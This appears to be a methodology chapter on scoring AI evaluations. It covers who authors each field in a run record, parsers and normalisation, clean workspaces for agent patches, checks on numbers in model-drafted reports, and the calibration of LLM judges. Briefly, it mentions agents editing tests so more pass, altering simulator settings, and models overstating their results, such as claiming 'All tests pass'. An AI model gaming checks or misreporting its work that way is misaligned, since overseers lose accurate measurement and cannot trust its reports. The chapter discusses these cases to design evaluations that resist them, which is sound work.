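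Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMRB*, apply this rule to engineering designs. Their benchmark gives models raw recordings of radio signals to analyse with code. One question asks for a filter that isolates a signal from an overlapping neighbour and keeps at least 80% of its bandwidth. The model submits the filter's frequency limits and the share of bandwidth it claims the filter keeps. The scorer calculates the share from the limits instead of relying on the model's claim. Only 19 of 560 attempts produced a design that the scorer could evaluate, and all 19 misstated the share by more than 3 percentage points. Fifteen of the 19 designs broke the requirements, keeping between 0% and 77% of the bandwidth when the models had claimed at least 80%. A scorer that relied on those claims would have passed all fifteen on the bandwidth requirement.

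### Naming the author of every field

To make the rule enforceable, the run record can name an author for each field: the model, a tool, the environment, the evaluator (or the evaluator's code) or a judge. For the coding agent whose patch passed seven of the evaluator's ten tests, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content | Author | What the scorer may conclude from it |
|---|---|---|---|
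| `task` | The bug report | Evaluator | What the agent had to do |
| `patch` | The agent's changes to the code | Model | Nothing yet, as this is the work to grade |
| `closing_message` | "All tests pass" | Model | That the agent made this claim |
| `agent_test_log` | Output of the tests that the agent ran | Tool, on the model's command | That the tool printed this text |
| `final_files` | Snapshot of the files after the agent stopped | Environment | What the agent left behind |
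| `test_results` | 7 passed, 3 failed | Evaluator's code | How the patch behaves on ten cases |
| `judge_note` | "Misses the case of empty input" | Judge | That another model holds this opinion |
| `verdict` | 0 | Evaluator's code | The result under the all-or-nothing rule |

The agent's test log is the hardest field to classify. A real test runner printed it, but the model chose the command and may have written the tests. Wu, Li and Huang (2026), in *Vibe-Trading*, settle such cases by origin. Their framework for financial agents distinguishes stored results, results the model can see, and results that count as evidence for the numbers in the model's final answer. A file that the model wrote or edited can't count as output of the calculation engine, even if its contents match an engine file exactly. The checker loses little under this rule, because it can use the engine's own file whenever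 one exists.

Recording who wrote the final field isn't enough, though. The old ComtradeBench scorer was the evaluator's code, but it awarded correctness points by comparing two things the agent had submitted. Each computed field should therefore also list the fields it read, so that a short program can trace every verdict to its sources and flag any that used `closing_message`. The trace should still lead back to `patch`, which the model also wrote, so the evaluator has to mark which of the model's texts are the work being scored (including the stated probability in a calibration test) and which are comments on that work.

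Existing log formats partly separate what the model writes from what the evaluator computes. According to Inspect's documentation on custom scorers, an Inspect score has a value and optional fields for the extracted answer, an explanation, a reason and metadata. The explanation can hold the full output of either the model under test or the judge, so the field's name doesn't show which model wrote it. Evaluators can record the author in the metadata. The same page recommends taking the question from `input_text`, which always holds the dataset's original wording, because the message history may contain an altered version.

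### From reply to answer

An evaluator usually turns a reply into a verdict in four steps. It parses the reply to find the answer, repairs small formatting errors, normalises different names for the same thing, and matches the result against ground truth. The evaluator's code handles the model's text at every step, and a careless rule can improve or damage the answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built a scorer without a language model to grade 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. The models under test reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, and the scorer's parser reads the decision from a dedicated field. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't reflect it. A scorer that searched the whole reply for the right words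 could have marked those answers correct.

The scorer then applies a fixed list of repairs. If a model writes `need` instead of `needs`, or `rational` instead of `rationale`, the scorer corrects the field name. It also removes unnecessary containers around an answer and converts non-standard category labels. Replies that remain unusable get one of two technical labels, one for broken JSON and one for readable JSON with the wrong structure. (How to count them is a question for a later section.)

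A repair is safe if it changes the form of an answer but not its content. Correcting a field name is safe by this standard, but converting a non-standard label is less clearly so, since somebody had to decide what the model meant. Whether a repair is safe also depends on the task. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, uses a language model to extract answers, and a review of its extractions listed one malformed formula as a normalisation failure because the extractor had copied it exactly instead of fixing it. If the task is to write a correct formula, the extractor was arguably right not to fix it.

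Normalisation relies on lists of equivalents. The cancer scorer converts the trade name Lonsurf to the names of the drug's components, and *EMRB* accepts "4-QAM" where its answer key has "QPSK", a type of radio signal. These lists reflect expert judgments too. For example, the cancer scorer treats FOLFOX4 as plain FOLFOX, which suits a question about the choice of drugs but would be wrong for one about the dosing schedule.

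Matching text is harder than matching names. When the guideline allows treatment to proceed, the cancer scorer compares the words of the model's next step with those of the reference and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. Overlap alone would not distinguish "start chemotherapy" from "do not start chemotherapy", so the scorer also checks for recommendations that use the reference's words but contradict it.

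An evaluator has to match each number in a reply to the question it answers before comparing it with the correct value. A reply about three radio signals may contain dozens of figures, and one of them could easily be near the correct value by chance. Zhang, Ji and colleagues match each value to its sub-question, unit and signal, and only then apply a tolerance chosen for that quantity. In one recording, a signal that sweeps across a range of frequencies is centred on −7.41 MHz, and an answer within 0.5 MHz gets full credit. GPT-5.5 reported −7.41 MHz. Llama 3.3 70B reported −9.0 MHz and lost the points, regardless of the other numbers in its reply. They check decisions in a similar way, so a reply that says "do not increase N" gets no credit for mentioning N when the right answer is to increase it.

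Even this careful matching doesn't show where a value came from. At the benchmark's easiest level, the prompt lists approximate frequencies within 0.05 MHz of the true values, so a model can earn 12 of the 100 points by repeating them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues disclose this and warn against reading scores at that level as evidence that a model can detect signals.

Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the cancer scorer's verdicts and agreed with 228 of 245, or 93.1%. This is encouraging, but the agreement rate is probably inflated because the oncologists saw each verdict before giving their own opinion. Only nine of the verdicts they assessed were "incorrect", too few to tell us much about how often the scorer rejects good answers.

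### How often does extraction go wrong?

Parsers can usually extract an answer from a model's reply. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies by hand and found a successful extraction rate of 98.7%, with 0.9% false positives. In nearly half of the failures, the reply gave several contradictory answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the parser got an answer from at least 99% of replies for 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The lowest rate was 93.8%, for a small Llama model writing complex mathematical notation. For *LogicSkills*, the estimate is 98–99% on 100 cases, though a human looked at only 15 of them and another language model screened the rest.

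Averages like these can hide large differences between models, which distort rankings. *ABCD* (2026) tries a series of search patterns on each reply to a multiple-choice question. The first pattern worked on more than 95% of replies from most models, but on only about 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because they left out spaces. When a pattern fails, the parser tries the next one. If the model has produced no answer, the scorer picks an option at random. This breaks the authorship rule in an unusual way, because the evaluator's code writes an answer that is then counted as the model's in the results table.

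A high extraction rate also says little about whether the scorer handles the extracted text correctly. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of error for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. Each model had to end its reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. The team scored the replies once with fixed search patterns and matching rules, and once with a language model that compared each reply with the reference. (Human annotators agreed with that model's labels 97.5% of the time.) The difference shows how many points the fixed rules cost:

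| Model and task type | Change in accuracy (points) | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open-form mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers taken from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Llama-3 70B did not follow the required format in more than 60% of its mathematics replies. It lost 29 points as a result, so somewhat under half of the unreadable replies must have contained a correct answer. Gemma-3 27B lost almost as much on passages, although the parser could read its replies, because its answers were often too wordy for the matching rule, which compares their wording with the reference. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose 6.

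These losses are far larger than the hand checks suggest, surely in part because this study used simple fixed rules, whereas *SLMJury* tries five strategies for comparing answers. Still, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues adapted their patterns from lm-evaluation-harness, so such simple rules are widely used.

### One answer, two parsers

A number format can be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. A widely used parser for it works as follows:

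1. Discard everything before the word that introduces the answer.
2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number that remains.
4. If the number contains a dot, delete any zeros at the end, and then the dot if nothing follows it.

The parser converts "2,000" in an English reply to 2000. In a French reply, the same number may appear as "2.000", with a dot separating the thousands. The parser initially keeps the dot, then deletes the three zeros and the dot, and returns 2. A parser that follows the French convention returns 2000.

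The original parser and some faulty questions made GPT-5 look much weaker in French than it was. It first scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Adjusting the parser to French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The gap between the languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. In Bengali, Gemma 3 models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which explained most of their low scores.

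A parsing fix for one language can cause errors in another. Treating every dot as a thousands separator would turn an English 12.5 into 125. Peter and colleagues do not claim that their improved parser is general, and they say that others should revise it before using it on new tasks.

The same thing happens within English. Inspect's documentation prints two example scorers. One takes the last number in the reply and accepts it if it is within 1% of the target, and the other is the familiar `includes()`. For the question "What is 18 × 7?", with a target of 126, they disagree on all of these replies:

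| Reply | Last number, within 1% | Target anywhere in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "126, checked in 2 ways" | Wrong (reads 2) | Right |
| "The answer is 1260" | Wrong | Right (finds 126 inside 1260) |
| "18 × 7 = 125" | Right (within 1.26 of the target) | Wrong |

Each scorer makes mistakes that the other avoids. A simple precaution is to run two parsers over the stored replies and have a person read the ones on which they disagree. At least one parser must be wrong in each of those cases, though this check won't catch errors that both parsers share. Storing the raw reply, the extracted answer and any repairs side by side also lets a reader see what the model wrote and what the evaluator's code extracted or changed.

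### Keeping the agent's workspace out of the measurement

A coding task has no short answer to extract, so the evaluator runs the agent's code instead. While working, the agent can usually edit files, install software and start programs. If the evaluator then runs the tests in the same workspace, the result depends on everything the agent left there, deliberately or by accident.

The remedy is to limit what the agent contributes to the measurement. Wu and colleagues face the same problem with trading strategies, which their system tests on past market data. An agent that wrote both the strategy and the simulator could change the trading costs along with the strategy. Their framework therefore fixes everything except the strategy:

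$$r = \mathcal{E}(\sigma; \theta, D)$$

Here $r$ is the result, $\sigma$ is the agent's strategy, $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluator's simulation engine, $\theta$ is the recorded conditions, such as costs and starting capital, and $D$ is the market data. The system uses hashes to verify frozen copies of that data. For the coding agent, $\sigma$ is the patch, $\mathcal{E}$ is the program that runs the tests, $\theta$ is that program's settings, and $D$ is the tests. Grynets and colleagues also require their testbed to keep the measuring instrument separate from what it measures.

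The evaluator can score the agent's work in a clean process. It stops the agent, copies out the patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the original program, and runs the tests there, so files and running programs left over from the agent's work have no effect. Each attempt needs a second environment, and some good work will fail. For example, if the repair needs a software package that the agent installed but didn't list in the patch, the fresh copy won't have it. The task description should specify whether that counts as a failure.

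Tests have to execute the program, so code that the model wrote still runs during the measurement. If the same process also writes the test report, that code could affect the report. A stricter design runs the program in one process, with no write access to the tests or results, and compares its outputs with the expected ones in another. Evaluators may have to rewrite existing tests for this, since many call the program's functions directly.

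**Restoring the evaluator's tests.** Suppose the ten tests are stored with the program, and the agent changes one of the three failing tests to expect what the program now does, perhaps for an honest reason. Eight tests then pass in the agent's workspace, but only seven pass when the evaluator restores the originals. The evaluator also has to restore every settings file, helper program and data file that the tests load, and can use hashes to confirm that each copy is the original. Restoring the tests discards any legitimate changes to them, so a task whose solution alters the expected behaviour needs updated tests from the start. It also doesn't help catch bugs that the original tests miss.

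Many agents change a database or send orders to a service. If the evaluator checks the outcome with a command inside the workspace, the result depends on tools that the agent could have altered. A service's reply can also mislead. Wu and colleagues point out that a broker may accept an order even though the confirmation gets lost, so a timeout doesn't mean the order failed or was rejected. Their system treats the order as unresolved until it has checked the broker's own records. An evaluator can similarly check the final state from outside the workspace, by querying the database through a separate account or reading a snapshot of the disk from the host machine.

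This requires access to the real system and enough time for changes to finish, since a snapshot taken too early will miss those still under way. It also covers only what the evaluator checks. For example, a check that the right customer got a refund won't detect that three other customers got one as well.

The argument for all three steps depends on who could have written the data the scorer reads. It doesn't show how many verdicts the separation would change, and that number presumably differs a lot between a short quiz and a long coding task.

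### Numbers in reports that a model drafts

Language models also draft reports about evaluations, and their text can get mixed up with the evaluator's results after scoring. The simplest protection is to have the model write a reference, such as `run1.tests_passed`, in place of every figure. A separate program, the renderer, then inserts the stored value, 7, when it produces the page.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a version that lets the model type the number but makes it attach the identifier of a record in a trusted dataset. The record states what the number measures, for which entity and time, its value and its unit. The renderer compares the typed number $\hat{v}$ with the recorded value $v^*$ under a declared policy. It may require an exact match, allow rounding, or accept equivalents such as "5K" for 5,000. It may also accept approximate values if the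 text includes a word like "about" and

$$|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|),$$

where $\delta$ is an absolute tolerance and $\rho$ a relative one. With $v^* = 62.4$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the limit is 0.624, so "about 63" passes and "about 64" fails.

The renderer marks a number as verified only if it passes the check. A number without an identifier is shown unmarked, even if it's correct, and one that fails the check is shown with a warning. Because the renderer assigns these marks, the model can't change them by writing "verified" next to a figure. Solatorio proves several properties, including that every marked number matches a record and that a stricter policy never adds marks. These properties follow almost directly from the definitions and apply only to the renderer. They don't show how reliably models attach identifiers, which Solatorio lists among the practical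 risks.

Evaluation reports need a fairly strict policy because small differences matter in them. If two models score 62.4% and 62.6%, rounding to whole numbers gives 62% and 63%. Both rounded figures pass, but the reader sees a gap five times the real one. Wu and colleagues partly address this with a rule for derived quantities. If the text reports a difference, the checker recalculates it and requires evidence for each number used.

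The most common and weakest check searches for each number anywhere in the results. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs that language models write, comes with a script that requires every number in the paper's text to appear, character for character, in a verified source document. This catches invented figures and copying errors, but not a real figure in the wrong place. Errors in small whole numbers are easy to miss because those numbers nearly always appear somewhere in the results. Suppose the coding agent makes three attempts that pass 7, 10 and 10 tests. "The first patch passed all 10 tests" is false, but a search would accept it because 10 is in the results.

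The check in *Vibe-Trading* would reject that sentence if its reference pointed to the first attempt, because a matching value from another run doesn't count. But the check covers only the forms of numbers that the software supports, and it doesn't guarantee that the units or the interpretation are right. For example, a sentence could give the correct figure, 7 out of 10, but wrongly describe it as the number of bugs the agent fixed.

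All of these checks assume that the stored result is correct. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) checks that result too, by comparing the source data, the analysis output and the prose. For an evaluation, that would mean rescoring the run records, comparing the new score with the stored metric, and comparing the stored metric with the text.

A report can mislead by leaving numbers out, even if every number in it is correct. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a brain-imaging study of obesity. One analysis found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. Reporting only the first number would badly mislead readers, and reporting an agent's pass@5 without its pass^5 has a similar effect.

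Their method, claim-locked reporting, therefore fixes the findings before the model writes anything. Software turns the statistical results into a list of claims, each with its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state it. Rules for known risks can then weaken the permitted wording or remove a claim, but never strengthen one. A renderer prints the numbers, and the model writes only the connecting sentences.

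Fan and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with a template in which the model chose the findings and a renderer printed them. Across repeated drafts from the same data, the template reproduced only 61.1% of the numbers, because the model kept choosing different ones. Claim-locked reporting improved on the template by 37.4 percentage points for brain-imaging reports and by 20.5 for summaries of clinical trials. The measure is the number of figures that two drafts share, divided by the number that appear in either. It counts two figures as the same if they differ by no more than 5%, so 62% and 64% accuracy would match. That tolerance is adequate for checking whether drafts report the same findings, but far too loose for checking an evaluation's results.

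The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what to report. For an evaluation, that might include the metric, its spread across runs and the number of attempts left out, whether or not they make the result look good. An unexpected pattern in the run records won't appear in the report unless a person notices it and adds a claim.

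## When can another model's judgment serve as a score input?

Code can't measure some outcomes, such as whether an essay is well argued, whether a summary covers what matters, or whether a chatbot corrected a user's mistake instead of agreeing with it. UK AISI's *Model Grading* recommends model judges for open-ended answers and for facts embedded in a long narrative. It also notes that tests for flattery, toxic language and refusals often have no reference answer for individual items, so the evaluator has to write the criterion into the judge's prompt.

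Even when a task needs a judge model, code can often check part of the output. If a report needs a correct total and a clear explanation, code can check the total and leave only the explanation to the judge. The judge's verdict can serve as a score input if the evaluator has used human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong on this kind of work.

### The judge as a measuring instrument

"Graded by GPT-4o" names only one part of the instrument. A judge has at least five parts, and changing any of them can change the verdicts:

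| Part | What it determines | Default in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact model version that grades | The model assigned to the grader role or, if there is none, the model under test |
| Prompt | What the judge sees | The original question and the final answer, without the rest of the conversation |
| Rubric | What counts as good work | The item's target text |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters each verdict | The provider's own, often a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed seed |
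| Verdict parser | Which words in the judge's reply become the grade | The last grade in the reply |

If an evaluator forgets to assign a grader, Inspect by default has the model grade its own work, although an option makes it raise an error instead. Another option lets the judge give half marks, so a partly right answer can score 0.5 under one configuration but must score either 0 or 1 under another.

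Inspect's default prompts also put a new random code around the submission in every grading request, so that the judge can tell the evaluator's markers from similar text inside the submission. This helps to keep the model's text apart from the evaluator's instructions, but it also makes every prompt different. As UK AISI warns, the judge can't reuse cached replies, and rescoring a log may not reproduce the original grades. Storing the judge's replies with the run record avoids the problem. (Later sections explain how to hash a judge's configuration and what happens to old scores when the judge changes.)

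Some evaluators use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they're all wrong on the same items, the majority is wrong on 20% too. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, alongside accuracy and bias.

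### One overall mark or several narrow questions

A judge can read a summary and give it one mark out of 1. Alternatively, it can answer several narrow questions, and code can combine the answers. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the answer $a_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For example, the evaluator might ask the judge three questions about the summary: does it state the main finding (weight 3), does it mention the main limitation (weight 2), and could a lay reader follow it (weight 1)? If the answers are yes, no and yes, the score is (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 0.67.

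If the judge gave only an overall mark of 0.67, a reader couldn't tell whether the mark was given for the same reasons. With separate answers, a reader can see that the summary lost a third of the marks for omitting the limitation, and can check this against the summary. The evaluator can also change the weights and recompute every score without calling the judge again.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the questions and weights. A summary can satisfy all three criteria and still be bad in a way none of them covers. Errors on heavily weighted questions also change the score a lot. If the judge wrongly answers no to the question about the main finding, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

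Whether narrow questions bring a judge closer to human marks is an empirical matter, and two studies from 2026 give apparently opposite advice.

### RULERS: a locked checklist with quoted evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, propose a method called RULERS for grading texts against a human-written rubric. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts the rubric into a set of traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels, and rules for what evidence each item needs.
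2. RULERS saves the result, computes its hash, and uses the same file for every text in the task. Converting the rubric again might produce different items, so the stability comes from converting it only once.
3. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. For an item such as "states a clear position", it has to copy words from a sentence exactly. For an item about organization, it has to cite a passage.
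4. Code checks that each quotation appears in the sentence or paragraph that the judge cited.
5. Code adds up the marks for each trait, divides by the maximum possible, and converts the result to the rubric's scale.
6. A regression, fitted to 200 texts with human marks, turns the trait scores and a few other signals into one number. A final step maps this number to the human scale so that the spread of marks matches the spread of human marks.

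For example, suppose a trait has five items and the judge marks them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. That's 6 of 10 possible points, or 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the preprint's worked case, a student essay got trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, with a mean of 3.5. Calibration converted the trait scores into a final mark of 4, the same as the human mark.

The evidence check catches quotations that the judge invented, but it doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the mark.

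Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes errors by the square of their size, so a mark that's off by two counts four times as much as one that's off by one. They compared RULERS with four other methods on four datasets, using four judge models. It came first in 14 of the 16 combinations. These are some of the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

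| Dataset | One overall mark | Overall mark, calibrated | Checklist without calibration (CheckEval) | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| WebNLG, text generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration explains part of RULERS's advantage. Calibrating the overall mark closes more than half of the gap on summaries and WebNLG, and about a third on the two essay datasets.

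The checklist may account for only part of the remaining gap. In the worked essay case, the regression also receives the essay's length and the judge's confidence, while the calibrated baselines use only their final marks. If human raters tend to give longer essays higher marks, the regression could agree with them more closely because of length alone. That might also help explain why the small Llama 3.1 8B model rises from 0.20 to 0.68 on the student essays, almost level with GPT-4o at 0.71.

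Hong and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Agreement fell in all twelve comparisons, but judging by the printed standard errors, only one drop is clearly larger than chance. Removing the final mapping to human marks lowered agreement on WebNLG from 0.61 to 0.50. Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement on student essays only from 0.71 to 0.68, with a standard error of 0.05 on the lower figure. Locking is still worth doing because it keeps the criteria the same for every text, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes the marks more accurate.

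### RAND's case for a single rubric

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work:

- Single rubric: one call with the whole rubric, which returns one mark.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and code adds up the answers.
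- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into subcriteria, and an optimizer sets their weights.
- DSPy: software searches for a prompt that reduces grading errors on a set of examples.

The team tested these methods with five judge models on four benchmarks that experts had graded: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 long biology answers (BioTAQ), and 70 attempts by agents to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). The measure was the average distance from the expert mark as a share of the scale, so lower is better. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results were:

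| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

"Split criteria" means decomposition on the first two benchmarks and the list of items on the other two. The single rubric is clearly best on HarmBench. On the essays and biology answers, the differences between most methods are within the margin of error.

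RAND's headline finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the single rubric on newer models with the same kind of prompt on weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model fine-tuned for grading). The improvement therefore comes from better models rather than the method. The table above compares the methods, and its results are more mixed.

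Some of the worst results also seem to come from faulty prompts. On TwistDNA, the DSPy prompt produced an error of exactly 0.188 with four judge models. On HarmBench, metaprompting produced an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with four of the five judges. Different models seldom make errors of the same size, so these prompts probably led them to give nearly every response the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy overfitted to its training examples, which other models, rather than people, had written and scored.

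Smaller models sometimes did better with separate questions. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 with separate questions, and two small OpenAI models also improved slightly. Perhaps small models are less accurate when they have to apply up to 22 criteria at once.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because RULERS fits its scores to 200 human marks and none of RAND's methods does. In Hong and colleagues' results, CheckEval, a checklist method without calibration, beat the single overall mark in only 9 of 16 combinations, about what we would expect if checklists alone made no consistent difference. On RAND's essays, decomposition did worse than the single rubric with all five judge models, though the gap ranged from only 0.002 with GPT-4.1 to 0.044 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

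Average error and weighted kappa also measure different things. Suppose a judge gives every ASAP 2.0 essay a 3. Human marks average 2.92 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so the judge's average error can't be more than about 0.20 of the scale. That doesn't look much worse than the 0.12 to 0.14 that RAND's judges achieved on similar essays, but its weighted kappa is exactly 0 because its marks contain no information about which essays are better. RULERS is designed to match the spread of human marks, which helps with kappa but can increase the average error.

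The tasks also differ. Essay rubrics combine several qualities, whereas HarmBench essentially measures only whether the model did the harmful thing, so dividing that judgment into nine subcriteria can easily introduce errors. Nobody seems to have run RULERS and RAND's single rubric on the same data with the same human marks, so these explanations remain untested.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and that seems right for an evaluator with few human marks, since it takes little compute and is rarely much worse. Someone with a couple of hundred marked examples can calibrate both a single mark and a checklist, then compare them on examples not used for calibration. A checklist may be worth using even if the two tie, because people can check its answers. But it uses more tokens. RULERS used about 4,800 per student essay, compared with 1,400 for one overall mark.

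### Scoring the same answer ten times

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested whether a judge model gives the same answer the same score each time. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each graded the same answers from a company's chatbot ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1, scoring every answer between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness.

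Completeness marks varied most. At temperature 1, Gemini was consistent on most questions, but it marked some answers 1 for accuracy on some runs and 0 on others. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed nearly all of Gemini's variation and reduced the GPT models' variation. It made little difference to the Claude models, and Haiku's completeness marks varied slightly more at 0 than at 1.

The models also disagreed. Both Claude models gave one answer almost no marks for relevance or accuracy because it described business tools, and they interpreted the question as asking what the assistant itself could do. The other models rated the answer highly. Repeating the test can't resolve such a disagreement, since each model may consistently apply its own interpretation of the question.

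The prompt probably increased the variation. It defined the ends of the scale only as "lowest" and "highest", which left the meaning of a score like 0.7 up to each judge. It also required a judgment of factual correctness without supplying the company documents or a reference answer. Any answer that amounted to "I cannot answer this question" was supposed to get 0. But when a chatbot explained why it couldn't provide a requested diagram, Gemini gave the answer 1 for completeness and GPT-4o gave it 0.5, though the rule arguably required 0. The study is a single preprint on private data and presents most of the variation in charts without exact values, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

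*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Across the 29 tasks in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took an average of 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability.

More votes make a judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because averaging repeated readings doesn't remove the judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an essay-scoring study that fixed its hypotheses in advance, found that nine of twelve judges were consistent enough with one reading and the other three with two. Yet they tended to be too strict or too lenient, and this bias differed between judges. The best judge came closer to the human marks than two trained raters came to each other, but on only one of four essay sets.

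Reliability statistics can also mislead. KR-20, a coefficient from exam research, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks test takers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. The coefficient depended mostly on the set of responses being judged, so a low value didn't mean that the judge was unreliable.

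### Checking a judge against human labels

To validate a judge, the evaluator has people label a sample of the outputs the judge will grade, without seeing its verdicts, and then compares their labels with the verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) validates judges in stages and drops those that fail along the way. It tests whether a judge replies in the required format, then whether its verdicts are right, and then whether they remain stable across different prompts.

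Percentage agreement is the most obvious measure and often a poor one. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, although it never catches an error. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the humans each label an answer "correct". For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so $\kappa$ is 0.

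For a pass rate, two separate figures are more useful than one. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly points out that judges of strong systems can look accurate simply because most of the answers they accept are correct.

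Estimating specificity requires enough incorrect answers. A random sample of 100 answers from a system that's right 90% of the time contains about ten incorrect ones. If the judge rejects seven of those ten, its specificity could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%. The evaluator can label more answers to find more failures, but shouldn't simply add answers that the judge rejected, because selecting by verdict distorts the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity.

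### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two error rates affect a published score. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers and $a$ the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones, so on average

$$a = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

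If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones ($q_0 = 0.7$), a system with 50% accuracy will score 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 on average, and one with 90% accuracy will score 0.84. On average, the score is too high for systems with true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. The judge also shrinks the differences between systems. Two systems with true accuracies of 50% and 70% would score 60% and 72%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 12.

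Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $a = 0.60$, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects only the metric and doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

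*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction for a judge's errors to peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs made a similar point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. If the judge calls 10% of pairs similar, the corrected figure is (0.10 − 0.032)/0.839, or about 8.1%. If it calls fewer than 3.2% similar, the formula gives a negative number and the study reports zero. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the study assumes the judge's error rates are the same for those pairs.

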